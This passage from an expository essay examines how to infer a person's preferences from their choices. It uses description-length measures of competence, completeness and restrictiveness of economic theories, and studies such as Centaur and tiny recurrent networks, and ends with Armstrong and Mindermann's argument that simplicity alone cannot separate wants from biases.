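Steiner applied the same trade-off to preferences. He called a preference competent if treating someone as an agent who has it makes that person easier to predict across a wide range of contexts. Suppose a man chooses two bananas over one at breakfast and at dinner, and still does after hearing the case against bananas. Anyone who knows that he prefers two can predict much of what he does. If his answer instead depended on how the question was worded, or on which arguments he had read first, the preference would be incompetent, even if he sincerely claimed to have it.

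As one possible measure, he suggested taking a model's bits of predictive usefulness over some timescale and subtracting its bits of complexity. If we measure usefulness as the bits saved compared with guessing by a fair coin, the formula becomes

competence = (bits needed without the model − L(*D*|*H*)) − L(*H*).

The number of bits needed without the model is the same for every candidate, so the most competent model also has the shortest total description. The table compares Sam's two models, assuming the constant model takes 10 bits to state and the stress model takes 30.

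| Days of data | Competence of the constant model | Competence of the stress model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43.1 bits | 28.9 bits |
| 365 | 183.8 bits | 185.1 bits |
| 1,000 | 521.0 bits | 559.2 bits |

However, neither model attributes any wants to Sam, and Steiner's search covers only agent-shaped models. Without that limit, he thought, a machine might find an excellent model of him in which nothing plays the role of a preference. The limit needs a careful definition because the noisy-choice formula can turn any forecast into a set of wants, adding only the few bits needed to state the formula. If models converted this way count as agent-shaped, the limit excludes almost nothing, and even a physics simulation could qualify. Steiner admitted that his definition was still "somewhat magical", meaning that it relied on a step he thought possible but didn't know how to carry out.

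Steiner also wanted the models to include human limitations. Some sequence of physical movements, such as typing out the right research paper, would presumably lead to a cure for cancer. Steiner doesn't make those movements, but he doesn't prefer cancer. A model that counts every physically possible movement as an available action would have to conclude that he either prefers cancer or is making an enormous mistake. The obvious remedy is to count only actions the person knows how to take, and Steiner left the details to common sense.

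Common sense isn't enough to determine which actions are available to Sam. He abstained on just one of his 50 stressful days. The other 49 are evidence that he wanted to smoke if he could have abstained, but they are little evidence of what he wanted if the craving left him unable to. Both readings fit the stress model's two rates equally well, so someone has to choose between them before inferring any preference from the record.

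One commenter asked how anyone could fail to get what they competently prefer. If more predictive preferences count as more competent, a machine that hands out one banana might do better to infer that people prefer two bananas except when it gives them one. Steiner replied that competence doesn't depend on how often people get what they want. Someone who has always received one banana at a time can still competently prefer two, if that preference helps explain how they have reacted to getting one. A person who grumbles at a single banana and hangs around while others are served is easier to predict if we assume they want another.

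Two competent preferences can also conflict. Steiner wants bacon and wants to stay slim, and both preferences help predict what he does. In other cases, nearly all the predictive evidence points the same way. The dolphin trainers' behavior is much easier to predict if we assume they want a clean pool than if we assume they want a pool full of small pieces of litter.

### The ideal gas law

Steiner compared preferences to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. The law works well for air at room temperature but badly for gases under very high pressure. Physicists don't expect it to cover every case, and Steiner thought we shouldn't expect a preference to either. "Sam likes strong coffee" can be a good model of what Sam drinks in the morning even if it doesn't help predict his smoking.

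The comparison fits the way people talk about wants better than it fits the competence formula. Van der Waals improved on the ideal gas law by adding two constants for each gas, to account for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them. Given enough precise measurements, his equation gives a shorter total description of them than the simpler law does. Engineers still use the simpler law because it is easy to work with and accurate enough for many jobs. If we keep simple models of people for the same reasons, the formula leaves those reasons out.

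### Theories that allow too much

Economists often test theories that give no probabilities and only divide the possible outcomes into those they allow and those they rule out. A theory that allows many outcomes passes easily. *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (Beatty and Crawford, 2011) notes that when shoppers pass a revealed-preference test, it is hard to know whether economic theory has triumphed or "almost anything goes". To tell the difference, Beatty and Crawford used a measure developed by Reinhard Selten, which *Properties of a measure of predictive success* (Selten, 1991) examines in detail.

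The hit rate *r* is the share of observations that the theory allows, and the area *a* is the share of all possible outcomes that it allows. Predictive success is

*m* = *r* − *a*.

Taken two days at a time, Sam's record gives 50 pairs of days. If his ten smokeless days fall in ten different pairs, the theory that he smokes on both days is right about 40 pairs. It allows one of the four possible outcomes, so it scores 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. The theory that he never abstains on both days is right about every pair, but it allows three of the four outcomes, so it scores only 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. The whatever-he-did model allows all four and scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a theory that forbids everything.

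Some respectable theories score just as poorly. Crawford and Tian define the area of the GARP test as the share of possible choices that pass it. If that share were 90%, the theory that shoppers maximise an increasing utility function would score 1 − 0.90 = 0.10, even if every shopper passed.

*Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (Demuynck, 2015) applied the measure to 671 Spanish households that bought tobacco. The theory that households maximise an unchanging utility function, which GARP tests, scored 0.012, too close to zero to count as a success. The paper's figures imply that about 92% of the households passed, but so did about 91% of randomly generated spending patterns. A model of rational addiction, in which past smoking affects how much people enjoy smoking now, scored 0.15. Only about 53% of households passed that test, compared with 38% of random patterns.

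Some economists divide the hit rate by the area instead of subtracting the area from it. By that measure, a standard model of lifetime planning scored highest in Demuynck's comparison, at 6.67, although his figures imply that only one household in the sample was consistent with it. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) notes that researchers use the difference more often, and that the difference tends to favour theories that explain more of the data.

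The difference has its own weakness, because it treats all misses alike. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) rebuilds Selten's measure in terms of description length and tries both versions on an experiment in which 96 people chose among eight possible plans for a cooperation game. In the theory with the highest predictive success, people care partly about what would happen if the other player acted as they do. It allowed three of the eight plans and covered 55% of the choices, so it scored 0.55 − 0.375, or about 0.18. Used as a code, however, it needed 3.2 bits per person, more than the 3 bits needed to name one of eight plans without any theory, because the 45% of choices it missed took many bits to encode. A version that allowed for noise, and so gave some unexpected plans a higher probability than others, needed only 2.7 bits.

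Cueva's version suits Steiner's purposes better because competence is also measured in bits. A theory can do better than random guessing on Selten's measure and still be a worse description than having no theory.

### Choices that the formula leaves open

A model's complexity depends on the language we use to state it. If the language has no word for "stressful" and Alice needs 100 more bits to define one, the stress model will take nearly five years longer to overtake the constant model. Grünwald describes a theorem that limits this problem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of any data differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. With enough data this difference hardly matters, but it can decide the result for a record as short as Sam's. No program can find the shortest description of every data set, so in practice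 researchers have to choose a more limited language.

Measuring complexity by counting a model's adjustable numbers avoids the choice of language but can mislead. Cueva simulated choices between lotteries using two theories with two adjustable numbers each. The first theory adjusts how much people value extra money. The second adjusts how they weigh probabilities and can fit a much wider range of behaviour. When the first theory had generated the data, two standard methods that count adjustable numbers identified it only 48% of the time. A description length that accounted for flexibility identified it 99% of the time.

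That method finds the highest probability the model can give to each record a person could have produced, adds up these probabilities, and takes the logarithm of the sum. The whatever-he-did model can give probability 1 to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ records Sam might have produced, so its complexity is 100 bits and it saves no bits. By my calculation from the same formula, the constant model's complexity is about 3.7 bits and the stress model's is about 6.5.

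That gap is smaller than the 5.8 bits the stress model saves. If Alice and Bob had agreed in advance to consider only these two models, the stress model would already be the better choice at 100 days. Most of the 20 bits in the worked example are therefore used to distinguish stress from everything else that might affect Sam's smoking, and the number of bits this takes depends on how many alternatives the language can express.

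The time span matters because the constant model has higher competence over 100 days, while the stress model has higher competence over a year. A longer span isn't always better, since Sam may change. If he quits next spring, a model fitted to ten years of data will mix two quite different periods.

The set of contexts matters too. Steiner gave extra weight to situations he might expect to face in real life. Suppose Sam moves to an easier job, where only one day in ten is stressful, and still smokes on 98% of stressful days and 82% of calm ones. The stress model would then save about 0.018 bits a day, and would take about 1,140 days instead of 343 to offset its 20 bits. The model becomes less competent even though Sam responds to stress exactly as he did before.

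Description length also ignores how long a model takes to run. Steiner thought modelling people as agents with goals was useful partly because nobody has infinite computing power, but his formula has no term for computing. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program, so each doubling of the time adds one bit. This penalty is mild, since a simulation that takes 10³⁰ steps would add only about 100 bits.

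A penalty for each day a model is used would give lasting protection. If checking Sam's calendar carried a penalty of 0.1 bits a day, the stress model would never be worth using, because it saves only 0.058 bits a day. But someone would have to decide how many bits a minute of effort or computing is worth, and the answer would depend on the predictor's resources. A predictor with more resources would then attribute different preferences to Sam, even though nothing about him had changed.

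### Competence and importance

Steiner acknowledged that a competent preference is not necessarily important to the person who holds it. Competence measures how useful a preference is for prediction, and people can be consistent about trivial things but confused about values they care deeply about.

Suppose Sam takes sugar in his coffee every morning. If a predictor started with no idea about this, knowing it could save up to 365 bits a year. Suppose Sam would also give his sister a kidney if she needed one. That choice will come up at most once, so if a predictor thought either outcome equally likely, knowing the preference would save at most one bit. If stating the preference takes more than one bit, then by the formula, the model should leave it out.

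Steiner did see a limit to this, asking how important a preference can be if it is practically worthless for predicting someone. Sam's willingness to give up a kidney might show in how often he calls his sister or what he does when she is ill, and a good model would take account of these. But some people care deeply about things that rarely affect what they do, perhaps because they are poor or frightened, or have never had the chance to act. Steiner's limit is plausible for them only if the contexts include choices they may never face, and a record of their behaviour can't show what they would do in those.

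## How much prediction complex models of human choice gain

A more detailed model of a person is worth its extra length only if it predicts enough better. Economists and psychologists have measured the improvement for gambles, games and simple learning tasks. They can also estimate how predictable the answers are, because they can ask many people the same question.

### Completeness

Recording Sam's 100 days takes 100 bits with no model, 46.9 with the constant model and 41.1 with the stress model. If the observer knows only whether each day was stressful, no model can do better on this record than the stress model. The constant model therefore saves about 90% of the bits that can be saved with that information (53.1 of 58.9).

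Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, call this share a theory's completeness:

completeness = (*E*(naive) − *E*(theory)) / (*E*(naive) − *E*(best)).

*E* is prediction error, "naive" is a crude baseline, and "best" is the lowest error anyone could reach with the same inputs. A model's completeness therefore depends on the inputs. The stress model is 100% complete when stress is the only input, but it would be only 59% complete if the inputs included measurements of every particle in Sam, because the lowest possible error would then fall to zero.

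Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to 8,906 answers from 179 students in Zurich, who had each considered the same 50 gambles with two possible outcomes. Each answer was a certainty equivalent, the smallest certain payment the student would take instead of the gamble. The naive baseline predicted that people value a gamble at its average payout.

Expected utility theory adds a curve for how much people value money, and weights each prize by its probability. Prospect theory also accounts for people treating probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. With the values that best fit the students' answers, a 5% chance counts as about 10%, and a 95% chance as about 70%. The best possible predictor was a lookup table that gave the average answer for each of the 50 gambles.

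The naive baseline had a mean squared error of 103.81, expected utility 99.67, prospect theory 67.38 and the lookup table 65.58. Expected utility was therefore 11% complete and prospect theory 95%. Expected utility gained so little because its best-fitting curve was almost a straight line, so its predictions were nearly the same as the baseline's. Even a huge neural network with the same inputs could improve on prospect theory by only about 1.8 points. The remaining 65.58 points of error exist because different students gave different answers to the same gamble, and reducing them would require information about the students.

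Other kinds of behaviour leave more room for improvement. Fudenberg and colleagues asked people to make up strings of eight coin flips, then tried to predict the eighth flip from the first seven. The best existing theory of how people misjudge randomness was only 24% complete. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) reviews such comparisons. It reports that economic theories are nearly complete for how people value simple gambles and for average cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but fall far short of machine learning for gambles with unknown probabilities and for people's first moves in unfamiliar games.

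### Restrictiveness

Prospect theory might score 95% because it describes people well, or because it can fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, distinguished between these explanations by fitting theories to invented data. They generated 100 random sets of answers to the 25 gambles in which the Zurich students could only gain. The answers had to obey a few basic rules, such as that the value given to a gamble could not be below its smaller prize, or fall when the chance of the larger prize went up.

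For each invented set, they divided the theory's smallest achievable error by the naive baseline's error. The theory's restrictiveness is the average of these ratios, which is 0 if the theory can fit every set exactly and 1 if it does no better than the baseline. Selten's measure counts only the data that a theory fits exactly, so a theory that comes close to fitting everything can look strict by his measure but have low restrictiveness.

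| Theory | Adjustable numbers | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory, money curve and one number for probabilities | 2 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Prospect theory, two numbers for probabilities | 2 | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory, all three | 3 | 0.95 | 0.29 |

The full version of prospect theory removed 71% of the baseline's error on random answers, compared with 95% of the removable error on real ones, so much of its success comes from flexibility. The version with two parameters for probabilities looks like the better choice, because adding the money curve raises completeness by only 0.04 but lowers restrictiveness by 0.20. The models in the two middle rows have the same number of adjustable parameters, but one is both more complete and more restrictive.

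The results also depend on the questions. When Fudenberg and colleagues switched to gambles with three possible prizes, the restrictiveness of prospect theory rose to 0.50, so a good fit on those gambles would be stronger evidence for the theory.

Completeness scores a theory only at its best-fitting settings, however badly the others fit. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a probabilistic version that takes into account all the settings a theory allows. Suppose one theory allows Sam's fixed rate of smoking to be anything from 0% to 100%, and another allows only 85% to 95%. At their best settings, both predict 90%. The probabilistic version penalises the first theory because most of the rates it allows would predict Sam's behaviour badly.

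### Neural networks and risky choice

In a 2021 study in *Science*, Joshua Peterson and colleagues trained neural networks on a large set of online choices between gambles to search for better theories of how people make such choices. As Liang describes it, they kept the structure of expected utility and prospect theory but let a network learn the curves for money and probability. The network version of prospect theory predicted new choices slightly better than the network version of expected utility, and better than prospect theory with the usual formulas.

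*Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* reports that even these learned curves left a lot of variation unexplained. The theory that came out of the study mixes several older ones, and the mix depends on features of each gamble, such as its largest prize and how widely its outcomes vary.

Some of the improvement may be specific to the people in the dataset. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared models and datasets in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* and found signs of bias in the online choices. When one gamble was plainly worse than the other, the online participants' choices were consistently closer to an even split. Thomas and colleagues suspected that these participants chose more noisily. If so, a network trained on their choices would learn the noise along with any preferences, and would predict more careful people less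 well.

A newer approach uses people's explanations of their choices. In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) used language models to identify the reasons people gave in their own words for choosing between gambles. The choices implied by those reasons matched the actual choices 95% of the time. An explanation can reveal which choice was made, so this is weaker than a forecast with 95% accuracy. The stated reasons gave a simpler account of the decisions than reasons inferred from choices alone. They also varied more with the type of problem than with the person, which fits Peterson's finding that the best theory changes from gamble to gamble.

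### Centaur

Prospect theory mainly covers choices between gambles. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. They wrote out the data from 160 psychology experiments as text, covering about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices. They then built a model called Centaur by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, Llama 3.1, to predict each participant's next response from the instructions and the session so far.

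The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with the original Llama and with 14 established models, each built for a particular kind of task. Centaur did better than the established models in all but one experiment. It left about 0.63 bits of uncertainty per response (converted from the paper's units), compared with 0.81 for the established models and 0.84 for Llama. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the participant's actual response, compared with about 57% for the established models.

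Binz and colleagues fitted each established model with a single set of parameters for all participants. Centaur reads everything a participant has done so far in the session, so it can adjust to a cautious or impulsive person. Part of its advantage may come from that adjustment, which a simple model could also make if researchers let its parameters vary between participants.

Measured by description length, Centaur's advantage is small for its size. It saves just under 0.2 bits on each of 10.7 million choices, or about two million bits in total. The roughly 105 million parameters that Binz and colleagues added to Llama take up about 1.7 billion bits as stored, and Llama itself takes up far more. If the stored size were the true length of the model, it would take nearly nine billion choices for the savings to match the size of the added parameters alone. A shorter description of the same model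 may exist, and someone who already uses Llama for other work already has most of Centaur. Still, a researcher who cares only about these experiments would need some reason besides total description length to prefer Centaur.

Centaur can also help researchers find simple models. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, some more reliable than others, liked them. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula, which scored 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a standard measure that penalises poor fit and extra parameters (lower is better).

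The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of its two parts, the score fell to 71.7. A formula that anyone can read now matched a model with 70 billion parameters, though only on one experiment with fewer than 100 participants.

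Liang describes a similar success with a game that people played repeatedly. The leading theory of how players learned was about 30% complete. Researchers examined a machine-learning model that predicted better, and noticed that players sorted their moves into two classes and tended not to repeat moves from the same class. Once the researchers added this to the theory, it predicted as well as the best algorithm.

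### Criticism of Centaur

Critics have questioned both how well Centaur predicts outside its training data and what its predictions show about the mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, tested the model with colleagues. According to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, an article on Kritik Bakis, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people commonly recall about seven. The team also got it to give reaction times of one millisecond. These failures of prediction suggest that Centaur's scores on familiar experiments are a poor guide to how it would do on very different ones.

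Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported on a later study suggesting that Centaur had mostly memorised patterns. Live Science asked Centaur's researchers about the findings but received no response before publication.

Binz and colleagues had run tests to address this worry. They tried Centaur on a familiar task with magic carpets in place of the usual spaceships, on a gambling task with three options when the closest training tasks had two, and on logic problems, which they had left out of the training data. Centaur predicted people's responses better than Llama did in all three tests. These results show that Centaur can handle some new material, but they don't rule out that it relies on memorised habits that happen to work across related experiments.

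*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects instead that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. It includes no mechanism for how people think, and researchers could train the same system on behaviour from any source, human or not. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur predicted people's moves in economic games with 64% accuracy, but only 35% for an artificial agent with matched statistics. However, that result applies to the model they trained and doesn't show what the same method could learn from other data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also questions the inference that a model shares the causes of human behaviour because it reproduces that behaviour, and calls for closer scrutiny of the training data. Even the critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* calls the collection of experiments a valuable resource.

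The objection about mechanism matters to someone trying to learn what people want, though a forecaster can ignore it. No part of Centaur represents what a participant wants, and applying the noisy-choice formula to its forecasts would only relabel them as wants.

### Very small networks

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted a separate, very small recurrent neural network to each animal or person. A recurrent neural network carries a set of numbers forward from one choice to the next and updates them after each result. Large networks may carry hundreds of these numbers, but theirs had as few as one to four.

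In one of their tasks, a monkey chooses between two actions, one of which is rewarded more often. Occasionally, the better action becomes the worse one without warning. The researchers compared their networks with more than 30 established models on tasks like this, using data from monkeys, rats and mice. Networks with two to four units generally predicted the animals' choices best, and larger ones did no better. A network with a given number of units also predicted better than every established model that tracked the same number of quantities.

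These networks have little memory, but those with one or two units have 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with two to ten for the established models. The networks outperformed the simpler models only after 500 to 3,000 choices per animal, so Sam's 100 days would probably be too few to fit one from scratch.

Ji-An and colleagues reduced this requirement by first training a large network on many subjects, then training a tiny one to imitate its predictions for a single subject. With this method, they needed only 350 choices from one mouse instead of 3,000. They also applied it to three tasks with 918 to 1,961 human participants, who each made only 150 to 200 choices. The best networks for people had 5 to 20 units, and those with 50 did about as well. Even networks with two to four units predicted better than established models that tracked the same number of quantities.

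Because so few numbers change from one choice to the next, the researchers could plot how each reward or disappointment shifted a subject's inclination to choose an action. The plots showed habits that the usual models leave out, such as learning at a rate that varies with the subject's current inclination. Such a plot describes how a subject's choices respond to rewards, so it comes closer than a bare forecast to describing what the subject wants, although the experimenters decided what counted as a reward.

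### When the setting changes

Most of these studies tested a model on data much like the data it was fitted to, but a helper often needs to predict what someone will choose in a situation that nobody has observed. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of prediction with certainty equivalents from 44 groups of people, drawn from 14 papers. It compared expected utility and prospect theory with two flexible algorithms: a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a form of regression that relies most on similar examples.

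When the researchers fitted and tested the models on the same group, both algorithms beat both economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher.

They then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. Because some groups are harder to predict, they divided each error by the lowest error that any of their models achieved when fitted directly to the new group. In the middle 90% of cases, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The random forest sometimes did as well as prospect theory, but its largest errors by this measure were much larger.

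Andrews and colleagues found evidence that the algorithms transferred poorly because the gambles changed between groups, rather than because the algorithms had overfit to quirks of the people in the first group. In 30 of the groups, each from a different country, people had valued almost exactly the same gambles. When the researchers used only these groups, the transfer errors of the theories and the algorithms were practically indistinguishable.

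A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose someone says a 50% chance of $10 is worth $3 to them. A decision tree trained on this one answer predicts $3 for every gamble. Expected utility fits a curve for the value of money to the answer, and can apply that curve to a new gamble. For a 10% chance of $20 and a 90% chance of $10, it predicts a little under $11, which is sensible. The tree predicts $3, even though the gamble pays at least $10.

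Centaur's results seem to show the opposite. On the gambling task with three options, Centaur left about 0.6 bits of uncertainty per choice, while an established model fitted to the two-option version left about 1.4. Random guessing would leave 1.58, so the established model hardly transferred. The most likely explanation is that Centaur's training data was more varied. Andrews and colleagues mostly trained their algorithms on a single group, and the gap narrowed when they used three. Centaur was trained on 160 experiments, and Llama had already been trained on a vast amount of text. A simple theory helps most when observers have seen a person in only a few kinds of situation, as they have with Sam.

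### Preferences in readable sentences

A language model can also predict someone's choices from a plain-language description of their preferences. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) represents each person by a short written account of their values. The profile is meant to keep most of the predictive information in the person's past judgements, in a form that the person can read and correct. Researchers can measure how much it keeps by comparing how well a model predicts new judgements from the profile and from the past judgements themselves. If the past judgements save 0.3 bits per prediction and the profile saves 0.2, the profile keeps two-thirds of the predictive information.

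*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) applies the idea to people's choices between pairs of AI responses. A language model proposes principles that might explain the choices, such as preferring the shorter answer. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and discards those that fit the data poorly. The remaining principles form a "constitution". Another language model then uses the constitution to choose between the same responses, and the researchers count how often it agrees with the original choices.

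Percentage agreement can make a short constitution look more informative than it is. Suppose people pick the first response half the time, and the constitution leads to the same choice as theirs in 75% of cases. If its mistakes are equally common whichever response people pick, it saves only about 0.19 of the one bit needed to record each choice. At 90% agreement, it saves 0.53 bits.

Adding exceptions to principles can raise agreement, but it makes the principles longer. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) includes a procedure that shows a language model the comparisons a principle gets wrong and those it gets right. The model then rewrites the principle to correct the mistakes, adding conditions or exceptions where needed. The revision could capture a real distinction, such as a preference for short answers only to factual questions, or it could add exceptions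 that fit those comparisons by coincidence. The paper's prompts limit each principle to 20 words, which somewhat limits coincidental exceptions. Testing the principles on new comparisons would show which exceptions hold more generally.

Even a 20-word principle can be that short only if its reader already understands the terms. How a language model applies "Select the more helpful response" depends almost entirely on how it interprets "helpful". If the people who made the comparisons interpret the word differently, they could approve the principle and still disagree with the model's choices.

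All these studies score models against what people chose or said, so none of them measures whether a better predictor is a better guide to what is good for the person. In Zurich, prospect theory predicted choices better than expected utility largely because it allows for people treating a 5% chance as if it were about 10%. Someone who does this would pay nearly twice the average loss to insure against a 5% risk. An adviser who thinks she simply dislikes such risks would sell her the policy, while one who thinks she is misjudging the odds would talk her out of it, and prospect theory's 95% completeness doesn't show which adviser is right.

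## Why simplicity does not pick out the right wants

If both advisers' accounts of what the customer wants fit her insurance choices, picking the simpler one may not identify what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who relies on simplicity alone can conclude that a person wants nothing, or even the opposite of what she actually wants.

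### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two functions. The reward function *R* gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality and all their biases. A planner and a reward function fit a person with policy π if

*p*(*R*) = π.

The observer is assumed to know the person's whole policy already, so she can predict what the person would do in any situation. Watching for longer won't help, and her only remaining task is to find the right pair.

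Suppose Sam only faces two situations. At the pharmacy, he can buy nicotine patches or walk past. At home, he can use the patches or throw them away. His policy is to buy them and then throw them away.

Any reward function fits this behaviour. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns "buy, then bin" for every reward function. Then *p*(*R*) is Sam's policy for any *R*. The same proof works for any policy and any number of situations.

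If we ignore ties, one action is better for Sam in each situation, so there are four possible rankings. A planner assigns one of four policies to each ranking, which makes 4⁴ = 256 planners. Whichever ranking is true, 64 of these planners produce what Sam does. An observer who starts out thinking all 256 are equally likely, whatever Sam wants, therefore gains zero bits of information about his wants by watching him.

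A machine that acts on the wrong reward function can do a lot of harm. Its regret is the best score it could have achieved on Sam's true reward function minus the score it achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who had studied machines that receive corrupted rewards. Whatever a machine does, its regret on some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Every reward function fits Sam's behaviour, so observing him can't rule out that reward function.

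For example, suppose a machine decides whether Sam uses the patches or bins them, and one option scores 1 and the other −1. The largest possible regret is 2. If the machine chooses using them with probability *q*, its expected regret is 2(1 − *q*) if using them is better and 2*q* if binning them is better. The larger of these is always at least 1, and it equals 1 only when *q* = 1/2, so the machine's safest policy is to toss a coin.

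### Degenerate decompositions

Many of the 64 planners are bizarre. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that a preference for short descriptions doesn't remove them. The table shows five planner-reward pairs that fit Sam's behaviour. Three are degenerate decompositions, which put all the information about his behaviour in either the planner or the reward.

| Pair | Scores for buying and walking past | Scores for using and binning | Planner |
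|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | Buys and bins, whatever the scores |
| Greedy | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | Takes the higher-scoring action |
| Anti-greedy | −1 and 0 | 0 and −1 | Takes the lower-scoring action |
| Craving | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | Takes the higher-scoring action at the pharmacy and the lower-scoring one at home |
| Reversed craving | −1 and 0 | −1 and 0 | Takes the lower-scoring action at the pharmacy and the higher-scoring one at home |

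All five make the same predictions but imply different advice for a helper. If the indifferent pair is right, nothing she does matters to Sam. If the greedy pair is right, she should buy patches for him and throw them away. If the craving pair is right, she should get him to use the patches, and if the reversed craving pair is right, she should keep him away from them.

To see why the degenerate pairs are short, take any pair that fits Sam and write it as a program. Applying the planner to the reward gives his policy, so one more instruction turns this into a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn that into a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, they set every reward to zero and have the planner follow the policy regardless. For the greedy pair, they give a score of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and have the planner take the highest score. Reversing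 both signs gives the anti-greedy pair. If these additions never take more than *c* bits, then

complexity of a degenerate pair ≤ complexity of any pair that fits + *c*.

This also holds for the simplest pair, so a degenerate pair is at most *c* bits longer than the shortest description available. If the simplest pair for a real person took a billion bits and *c* were 50, the degenerate pairs would take at most a billion and fifty bits.

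A similar argument applies to reversed wants. Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), because the two minus signs cancel. A model in which Sam wants to quit but gives in at home is therefore about as simple as one in which he wants to avoid patches but keeps buying them by mistake.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann considered adding a penalty for running time, such as Levin's, but the indifferent pair takes hardly longer to run than the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent pair, which has no reward to describe, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy pair. We could require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but someone could meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair at the pharmacy and the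 greedy pair at home.

### Theorems and conjectures

The theorem that every reward function fits some planner doesn't depend on any measure of simplicity, and neither does the regret bound. The results about complexity require a language in which the extra instructions are short. Someone could invent a language where they aren't, such as one that writes the craving pair as "0" and needs millions of symbols for every other pair. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the requirement is mild because the instructions take only a few lines in ordinary programming languages.

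Even then, the results show only that degenerate pairs come close to the minimum complexity. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a hypothesis ten bits simpler than another is about 1,000 times more likely. If the right pair were the simplest by ten bits, an observer who followed the prior would choose it over the degenerate ones.

Armstrong and Mindermann therefore needed a further claim, that any pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the simplest pair. They offered this as a conjecture, mainly because a reasonable pair must specify so much about human biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an example of anchoring. A full planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each product, and why it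 seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also pointed out that people disagree about what counts as irrational. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another experiment, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A particular split between wants and mistakes therefore seems to contain information about whoever made it. People have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for making the split.

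### Could the right pair be the simplest?

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that none of this shows that the right pair is longer than the alternatives. Perhaps the shortest way to generate Sam's behaviour is to start with what he really wants and apply his real planner. A program for the indifferent pair would then have to contain the right pair to work out what Sam does, plus an instruction to ignore his wants. That would make the program slightly longer, so simplicity would favour the right pair.

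On this view, the complexity of human biases is irrelevant. If human behaviour is enormously complex, the right pair could be too and still be the simplest one that fits it.

Kokotajlo also thought the same argument would wrongly imply that simplicity can't identify the right theory in physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by applying laws to initial conditions. But we could instead start with an empty universe and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, or put the whole history in the initial conditions and have the laws do nothing. Each of these is at most slightly longer than the simplest real theory. Physicists have not found a complete theory either, yet many people think simplicity would identify the right one given enough data and computing power.

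Armstrong answered that the right planner and reward contain information that behaviour doesn't. They imply that anchoring is a bias but paying more for better chocolate is not. Someone who knows only what people pay would see both as patterns in the prices. A program for the right planner and reward must be at least as long as the shortest program that generates both a person's behaviour and a complete account of their biases. He compared this to two compressed files, one containing a picture and the other containing the same picture and a second, complicated one. The file with both pictures has to be larger unless the second can be worked out from the first.

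Kokotajlo objected that this assumes the point in dispute. If the shortest program for Sam's behaviour already contains the right planner and reward, anyone who has it can work out his biases with almost no added complexity. Armstrong accepted that this was possible, but nobody had found a simple way to derive biases from behaviour, and he took that as evidence against it. The evidence is fairly weak, because nobody has ever had a complete policy to work from.

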